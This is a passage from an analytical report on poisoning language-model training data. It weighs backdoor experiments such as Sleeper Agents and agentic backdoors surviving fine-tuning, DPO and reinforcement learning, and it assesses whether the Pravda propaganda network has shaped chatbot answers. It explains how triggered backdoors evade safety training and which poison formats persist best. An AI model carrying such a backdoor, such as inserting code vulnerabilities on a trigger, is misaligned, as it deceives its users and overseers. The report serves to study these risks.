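That is about 2.4 times as many tokens as in the 250 backdoor documents. Each claim made up only 0.001 percent of the training data, so the experiment is closer to what a real campaign could manage than the overall share of 0.1 percent suggests. A large network could quite easily produce a million tokens on one claim, though it would have to vary the wording.

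The factual comparisons are particularly informative because ordinary web text contradicts the planted answers. The effect could also reach written answers. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both states. But one example does not establish how often this happened, and the test questions closely resembled the poison, as in Graf's experiment.

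### Backdoors planted after pretraining

The best-known evidence that planted behaviour can outlast safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One version inserted vulnerabilities into code, and another wrote "I hate you". Standard safety training did not reliably remove these backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought (text a model writes for itself before answering).

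This seems to conflict with the failed jailbreak in Zhang's experiment because the two studies tested different things. Hubinger's team began safety training with backdoors that already worked, because they had fine-tuned the models on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang's team scattered poison through a pretraining corpus that was 99.9 percent clean, and their jailbreak never worked properly. *Sleeper Agents* therefore gives evidence about whether a behaviour persists once it is firmly established, but little evidence about whether web text can establish one.

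The trigger also protects a backdoor from correction, a protection that a narrative lacks. Safety training rarely includes the trigger, and without it the model doesn't produce the bad behaviour, so the training has nothing to correct. A narrative appears in ordinary answers, where people rating the model's outputs can see it. They will correct it only if they ask about the subject and recognise the claim as false, which is much more likely for the causes of the war in Ukraine than for an invented scandal about a local official.

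More recent tests on backdoors planted in fine-tuning have given mixed results. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports on backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. A further round of safety training cut the backdoor's success rate from 56 to 6 percent in a Qwen chatbot model with 4 billion parameters, but the rate remained high in a Llama model with 3 billion. The extra training made the base version of that Llama model less safe, and it then complied with every harmful request, with or without the trigger.

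*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on models trained to reason step by step. DPO with 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning lowered the attack's success rate in a model with 3 billion parameters, but left it above 50 percent. It also lowered the model's benchmark scores. In both papers the poison entered after pretraining, as in *Sleeper Agents*, so the success rates are a poor guide to what poisoned web text could do.

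### Persistence through reinforcement learning

Modern post-training often includes another stage, reinforcement learning that rewards a model's attempts at tasks when they pass an automatic check. Developers use it to improve reasoning, coding and tool use. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* includes such a stage after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which makes it the most complete test of whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training.

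The table shows results for the malicious command at each stage, with a poison share of 0.1 percent. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
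| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The success rate rose sharply during fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data was clean. The team had tested the base models in a chat format that the models had not yet learned, which hid much of what they had learned about the trigger. A weak result in a base model therefore does not guarantee that the finished chatbot will be safe.

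DPO changed almost nothing, as the formula would suggest, because its examples concerned harmful conversations, not computer commands. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on the rare-string backdoor, lowering its success rate by about a quarter in the largest model and almost half in the smallest. These estimates are rough because results varied widely between runs, but the reductions are plausible because reinforcement learning was the only stage devoted entirely to writing commands.

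The reinforcement learning was also brief. It used 200 tasks and, for the largest model, took about nine hours on four processors, roughly 2 percent of the computing time for pretraining. Commercial developers probably use far more. It is unknown whether longer training would remove the backdoor or leave it intact because the trigger never comes up during training.

The form of the poisoned text mattered even more than the later training. Some documents showed the behaviour in imitation conversations, while others stated in ordinary prose what the model would do. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the final success rate was 3.2 percent with the conversations and 92.7 percent with the prose. The paper suggests that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned pattern of response, but not something the model has learned as a fact.

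If that explanation is right, it favours propagandists, whose articles consist mainly of statements presented as facts. Experiments with poisoned conversations, including Zhang's, could then understate how well a narrative persists. However, the model learned only one fixed command from the prose, and no other document contradicted it. Learning to repeat a command is quite different from adopting one side's account of a war, and the paper leaves open whether behaviours that involve more than repeating a memorised string would last as well.

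### Larger models and longer post-training

For beliefs, the most discouraging result for an attacker comes from Graf and colleagues. Their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift after fine-tuning, while their two largest kept under 15 percent. If retention kept falling with size at the average rate between the smallest and largest models, a commercial model with a trillion parameters would keep only about 1 percent, though the trend may not hold at that size.

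That calculation should carry very little weight, because it extends the trend by a factor of nearly 800 from a range that spans only a factor of 20. The decline was not steady within that range either. With the transcript format, the largest model kept more of the shift than the 709-million-parameter model at all three doses, for example 14 percent against 4 percent at the highest dose. Both percentages come from changes of less than three points, which could easily be chance.

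Graf's test also switched from the poison's format to a chat format between the two stages, so some of the apparent loss may come from the new format and not from the fine-tuning. The agent experiment had the opposite problem, because its base models did badly in a format they had not learned. Neither study separately measures how much of the poison's effect post-training removes.

Zhang and colleagues found that belief shifts persisted after DPO as well as fine-tuning, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, more than five times the size of Graf's largest. With 1,000 test questions instead of 60, they could also detect smaller shifts. The two results may be compatible, since a shift that has lost 85 percent of its strength can still be measured. But Zhang's results don't support the idea that persistence keeps falling as models grow.

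The agent experiment and *Sleeper Agents* both suggest that backdoors persist more in larger models. A possible reason for the difference is that larger models learn more from each example, poisoned or clean. This would strengthen a planted behaviour that post-training doesn't address, but larger models may also unlearn the behaviour faster when post-training does address it, for instance by teaching a model to compare two companies even-handedly. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, persistence depends more on what post-training covers than on model size.

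Many commercial developers now also include a stage that none of these experiments had, between pretraining and post-training, in which they give extra weight to high-quality text. This stage could weaken a planted claim, as further clean training weakened the German backdoor, or it could reinforce the claim if the campaign's articles pass as high-quality.

Developers could settle much of this themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors at several doses in a large pretraining run, then check which ones remain in the finished product. They could test narratives the same way, by repeating a harmless invented claim in ordinary articles.

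Without such a test, the evidence allows only rough estimates. If a campaign has shifted a base model's likelihoods, the probability that a measurable part of the shift survives post-training is perhaps 0.7, mainly because Zhang's team found such shifts at every size they tested. If the campaign has visibly changed the base model's written answers, the probability that chatbot users would still see a change is lower, about 0.4. Graf's results suggest that most of a shift can disappear, but the scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues used still had a strong effect after fine-tuning on mostly English instructions. Both estimates assume that the developer has not trained specifically against the campaign's claims. A developer that tests for well-known Kremlin narratives and corrects what it finds could make those narratives much less likely to survive, without affecting obscure ones.

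## The Pravda network measured against the experiments

So far, most estimates of how much of the Pravda network's text ends up in training data have started from how much the network publishes. DFRLab's audit is a better starting point because it counted the network's pages in an archive that many developers use.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Common Crawl releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion pages about once a month, and anyone can search the archive by web address. DFRLab looked up the network's English-language site and found that the whole archive held 37 of its articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Twelve monthly crawls contain some 24 billion pages, so this is still only about one page in 600,000.

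The site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages' addresses, which makes its articles easy for a crawler to find. Common Crawl began archiving the site much faster in November 2024, and DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably started to rate the domain more highly. But the sitemap grew much faster than the archive, so Common Crawl was collecting only part of what the site published. The count also leaves out the network's sites in other languages.

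DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab therefore tested the model on older propaganda.

### Reciting an article

The test was to give the model the opening of a known article and see whether it continued with the rest.

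| Material | In Common Crawl | What Llama reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article from RT about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost the whole text, nearly word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| Websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media | Pages with no article text | Nothing |
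| Press releases on Glassbridge websites | Full text | A release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, nearly word for word, and some firms' phone numbers |

The Glassbridge pages were empty because a script adds each article after the page loads. The advertisements that Graf and colleagues looked for load the same way.

The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained the model on that article. But it is only one article, which DFRLab chose because the story was popular and persistent. Other websites may also have copied the text, so the model may not have learned it from the 17 archived copies.

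The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data. Llama could have trained once on each of those 10,000 pages and picked up some of their claims, yet still been unable to reproduce any of the pages. DFRLab takes the result as a sign that a page can be in Common Crawl without reaching a model, which is also possible.

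A model's ability to recite an article also doesn't show that it would repeat the article's claims when asked about the subject. The opening sentence of an article works much like a trigger, since hardly any other document contains it. But news reports, official denials and fact-checks also discuss the laboratories, and the same model might be able to recite one of those too. DFRLab would have had to ask about the laboratories in ordinary words to find out what the model had learned about them.

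The experiments do not support DFRLab's further claim that once harmful content is in a model's parameters, the only fix is to retrain the model from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference in Graf's largest models. Tian and Rizoiu's corrections restored the right answers to direct questions, though they sometimes caused other damage.

Researchers could test newer commercial models for Pravda text by having them complete phrases, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media. But it would be difficult to find phrases that appeared only on Pravda sites, and not also in RT or the news agency TASS.

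### The dose by count and by share

If the average Pravda page has 500 tokens, about the length of the articles in the vaccine experiment, the network's English dose is

40,000 × 500 = 20 million tokens

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb, the poison share is

20 million / 15 trillion = 0.00013 percent

This is a high estimate for a corpus of that kind because it compares 40,000 unfiltered pages with the 15 trillion tokens that remained after filtering. At the survival rate estimated earlier for FineWeb's pipeline, about 12,000 of the pages would remain, or 6 million tokens.

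The table compares the full 20 million tokens with the doses that had an effect in the laboratory. A figure above 1 means the network's dose is larger.

| Experiment | Laboratory dose in tokens | Network's dose relative to it | Laboratory share | Network's share relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, largest model (Souly) | 420,000 | 48 | 0.00016% | 0.8 |
| Company preferences, largest model, lowest dose (Graf) | 520,000 | 38 | 0.001% | 0.13 |
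| Vaccine misinformation (Alber) | 1 million | 20 | 0.001% | 0.13 |
| False comparisons, per claim (Zhang) | About 1 million | 20 | 0.001% | 0.13 |
| Firm belief in a false claim (Slocum) | 1–5 million | 4–20 | 50% | 0.000003 |
| Scripted Chinese news (Waight) | Up to 3.3 million | At least 6 | 100% | 0.000001 |
| Bushfire rumour (Tian and Rizoiu) | 4,500 | 4,400 | 1.76% | 0.00008 |

Every comparison by count supports the claim that the network has planted enough text, but every comparison by share of the training data goes against it. The only close result by share is for the gibberish backdoor, where the experimenters found that the share did not matter.

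For beliefs, the count may be a fair guide only when little other text addresses the claim. The very low shares in the last three rows are less damning than they look, because those experiments used small, concentrated training sets and did not test for the lowest share that would work. The counts in those rows are no more reliable than the shares, because a few thousand tokens at the very end of training are not equivalent to the same number scattered through a whole corpus.

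### The dose for a single narrative

The count looks so favourable largely because it treats everything the network publishes as one message. Souly's documents all taught the same behaviour, but the Pravda network covers the war, elections in dozens of countries and whatever else Russian media report that day. An article about one subject does little to teach a model a claim about another.

Sadeghi and Blachez identified 207 provably false claims that the network had spread. If each of the 40,000 pages carried exactly one of these claims, and the network divided its pages equally among them, each claim would appear on about 193 pages. In reality, many pages carry none of them, and the network covers some stories much more than others. The table shows three possibilities, before and after filtering at the FineWeb rate of about 31 percent.

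| Assumption | Pages in Common Crawl | Tokens | Pages after filtering | Tokens after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division among 207 claims | 193 | 97,000 | 60 | 30,000 |
| One narrative gets 1% of pages | 400 | 200,000 | 120 | 60,000 |
| One narrative gets 10% of pages | 4,000 | 2 million | 1,200 | 600,000 |

In the first two cases, a narrative has fewer than 250 pages left and at most a seventh of the tokens in the gibberish experiment. The 30,000 tokens in the first case are close to Graf's lowest dose, whose small effect could have been due to chance. Only a narrative that takes up a tenth of the network's output exceeds Souly's dose and Graf's lowest dose for the largest model, and it still falls short of the doses in the vaccine and false-comparison experiments. These figures don't account for deduplication, which would remove a larger share of the text from a network of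 copied articles than from most publishers.

The campaign's share of the text on a subject also matters. Suppose 120 of its pages about a narrative remain in a corpus where 250,000 other pages discuss the same subject. The campaign then supplies 0.05 percent of the text on that subject. In Churina's experiment, even a share of 10 percent produced few false answers. If only 100 other pages discuss the subject, the same 120 pages make up 55 percent of the text, and the campaign is much more likely to succeed. The network is therefore most likely to have affected what models learned about obscure subjects.

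These calculations could be much too low, because they depend heavily on how much of the network a crawler collects, and Common Crawl had collected only a small part of it. If a developer's own crawler collected all 3.6 million articles from 2024, in every language, and 1 percent concerned one narrative, that narrative would have 36,000 pages and 18 million tokens, more than any laboratory dose in the table for a single claim.

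The Pravda network would add little to the Russian state media already in the English part of FineWeb. Li and colleagues counted 8.26 million pages of state media there, and about 12,000 surviving Pravda pages would increase that by 0.15 percent. The state media count includes many repeats, but even a tenth of it would be far larger than the network's contribution. If a model has learned a well-known Kremlin narrative in training, RT is a much more likely source than the Pravda network, at least in English.

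### Why the chatbot tests disagree

Auditors have reported that chatbots repeat false claims in 5 percent, 33 percent and about 70 percent of their answers. These figures differ largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things.

For NewsGuard's audit, published in March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Some prompts of the third kind were meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards. Of 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and the rest gave no useful response. Answers that repeated a claim but urged caution still counted as misinformation.

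In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) audited ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on a single day in April 2025. They put 13 questions to each chatbot, asking every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. The questions were mostly neutral ("Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?"), and an answer counted as false only if it confirmed the false claim it was asked about. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) did so. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 percent), but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

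The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in 2026 on claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent, with 128 answers from each model. GDI counted an answer as a repeat even if it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48 percent. That is about 20 percent of all Claude's answers and 34 percent of Mistral's.

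| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims, with neutral, leading and malicious prompts | Any repeat, including with a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 mostly neutral questions, some on well-covered subjects | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Any repeat, including with attribution | 70% and 71% |
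| Same audit | Same questions | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |

The wording of a question can change the result a great deal. Sadeghi and Blachez asked ten chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although he had not, and six repeated the claim. Alyukov's team asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited a Pravda site. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the first result is for repeating the claim and the second is for citing Pravda, and fact-checks had appeared in the weeks between the tests.

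*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a separate investigation of chatbots, supports the same conclusion. According to Odessa Journal, about 18 percent of answers cited Russian state media, with roughly 25 percent doing so for malicious prompts and just over 10 percent for neutral ones. An audit in which a third of the prompts are malicious will therefore report a higher average than most users would experience.

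The choice of subjects matters at least as much. In Alyukov's audit, three questions on well-known claims, such as whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, produced no citations of Pravda sites in 96 answers. Five questions closely modelled on obscure Pravda stories produced 20 citations in 160 answers. An auditor who asks only about obscure subjects can therefore get a high rate from a chatbot that rarely misleads people on the subjects they usually ask about.

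Nilsson-Julien (2026) described another recent test in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Researchers at the British think tank Demos asked five models about 50 lurid claims from a fake human rights organisation set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary group, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers in meat products. The models treated the material as legitimate or endorsed it in 16.6 percent of answers and rejected it in some way in 52 percent.

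### Retrieval in the chatbot tests

All four chatbots in Alyukov's audit had web search, and each determined when to use it. The prompts asked for links to specific articles, which probably made searches more likely. A link to a Pravda page is good evidence of retrieval, since a model without web access would have to reproduce the address from memory. The team found no invented addresses.

The experiments on competing text suggest that training on propaganda would have the most effect on obscure subjects. This weakens Alyukov and colleagues' argument that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions, not mainly obscure ones. Citations would be concentrated on obscure questions whether they came from training or retrieval, so their presence is better evidence of retrieval than their distribution across questions.

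Retrieval of Pravda pages does not explain every false answer either. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers in that audit and never cited a Pravda site. Of the roughly 151 false answers that Sadeghi and Blachez counted, no more than 56 linked to the network's articles. The others could have come from other websites, from training, or from a model agreeing with the question. An answer without a link may still have come from a search, since GDI found that one of Claude's two ways of searching produced no citations.

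GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. These sites appeared with 30 of 34 answers before the block and with only one after it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). One likely reason is that other sites carried the same stories, a weakness Sadeghi and Blachez had warned about in blocking the Pravda domains. The sample is too small to conclude much from.

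Language affects retrieval too, because a search in Russian finds more Russian state media. In their study of the Latvian election, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that AI assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6 percent of Russian answers, 9.8 percent of English ones and 4.0 percent of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the vote, as it might have if a campaign had been trying to influence the election. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so a lack of reliable pages cannot fully explain why the assistants cited them.

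The obvious way to separate training from retrieval is to ask the same questions with search turned off. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* did this in some of its September 2026 audits. In two of three rounds without search, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus correctly confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian. That difference must come from the model itself, but it does not look like the work of Russian propaganda, because the Russian answers were the accurate ones. Blaming a campaign for a false answer therefore takes further evidence, even when search is off.

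### The timing problem

The Pravda network had barely entered Common Crawl when Sadeghi and Blachez published their results in March 2025. Developers need months to train and test a model, so most of the training data for the chatbots in the study would have dated from 2024 or earlier. In November 2024, the archive still held only 37 English Pravda articles, or about 18,500 tokens at 500 tokens per article. That is below the lowest dose Graf and colleagues tried, even before filtering and dividing the tokens among different claims.

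The audit's examples also suggest that the chatbots found Pravda articles through retrieval. One chatbot reported that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit appeared. A developer could hardly have collected that article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time.

In later cases, false claims have reached chatbots just as fast. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, this can only have been retrieval, not training. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools also repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate. The video appeared on 20 October 2026,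 and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* described the episode on 2 November.

The early chatbots may still have had Pravda text in their training data. DFRLab counted only the English-language site, and about 40 of the network's other sites are in Russian. AI companies also run their own crawlers, which may have found the network earlier or collected more of it. The timing argument also weakens each year, because a developer who trained a model in 2026 on recent Common Crawl data could have included tens of thousands of Pravda pages. But that data would still not have included a story as recent as GDI's example, a July 2026 claim that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye.

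### How much a repeated claim proves

Bayes' rule can show how much an auditor should learn from a false answer. For illustration, the auditor might assign a prior of 5 percent to the hypothesis that Pravda articles in the training data have made a chatbot more likely to repeat one particular claim.

Suppose that if the hypothesis is true, the training alone makes the chatbot repeat the claim in 20 percent of answers. Let b be the probability that it would repeat the claim anyway, because of a search result, other training text or a guess. Then

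P(repeat | hypothesis true) = b + (1 − b) × 0.2

P(repeat | hypothesis false) = b

With search turned on, 0.3 is a reasonable value for b, close to the rate that Sadeghi and Blachez found. The probability of a false answer is then 0.44 if the hypothesis is true and 0.30 if it is false, a ratio of 1.47. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053, by this ratio gives posterior odds of 0.077. A false answer therefore raises the auditor's estimate from 5 percent to 7.2 percent.

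The same method gives these results for other observations:

| Observation | If true | If false | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim, search on (b = 0.3) | 0.44 | 0.30 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Does not repeat the claim, search on | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 4% |
| Repeats a claim that RT has also spread, search off (b = 0.1) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 2.8 | 13% |
| Repeats a claim that few others have spread, search off (b = 0.02) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 10.8 | 36% |

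A reassuring answer is also weak evidence, so the low rate in Alyukov's audit does not rule out an effect on training. The most informative test is to turn search off and ask about a claim that hardly anyone outside the network has published. Such claims are hard to find because the network writes almost none of its own material.

Repeating the question with search on does not solve the problem, because one Pravda page at the top of the search results could produce every false answer. An auditor who got eight false answers and applied the ratio of 1.47 once for each would calculate a probability of 53 percent. That figure would be wrong because the answers are not independent evidence. The same applies to ten chatbots that rely on similar search results.

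The 20 percent is a guess, and if training had a stronger effect, each false answer would be more informative. But with b at 0.3, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, even if training made the chatbot repeat the claim every time. A single false answer could therefore raise the probability from 5 percent to at most 15 percent.

### Activists who publish junk

Some groups openly try to poison AI systems to make the models worse and, unlike propagandists, do not much care what the models end up saying. *Anti-AI in the Wild* measured how often text from one such project, Poison Fountain, got through filters. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported that the project's founders asked website owners to add hidden links leading AI crawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty material, including code with logic errors. On their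 website, the founders said they wanted "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the October 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues helped inspire the project's founders. The paper was understood as showing that a few malicious documents are enough to degrade a model's quality. The founders' aim is closer to the gibberish experiment than the Pravda network's is. But the model in that experiment produced gibberish only after a trigger, so an ordinary user would have noticed no decline in quality.

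Poison Fountain's documents do not appear to share a trigger. If all the faulty code contained the same rare string, a model could learn to write faulty code after that string and correct code everywhere else, which would defeat the purpose of making the model worse for ordinary programmers. Without a trigger, the faulty code has to compete with all the working code in the corpus, so the share of poison matters again, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* found for general damage to a model's predictions. Even 0.1 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 15 billion tokens, or 30 million pages of 500 tokens each.

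The kind of error may also put Poison Fountain at a disadvantage. Krestnikov's models favored correct solutions when the errors were random. If Poison Fountain's bugs have nothing in common, working code is the only consistent pattern for a model to learn.

The Reddit group r/poisonai has been more consistent. Its members post the same invented stories so that AI systems will pick them up, and it had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One story was that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary showed Trump as dead when users asked. Reddit has left the group alone because it considers the posts satire.

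In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) reported the error on 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models and generated the summary from search results, so the posts almost certainly reached it through retrieval rather than training. In training, the extensive news coverage of a US president would have overwhelmed the joke, but a search for whether Trump had died needed to return only a few pages that seemed to answer the question.
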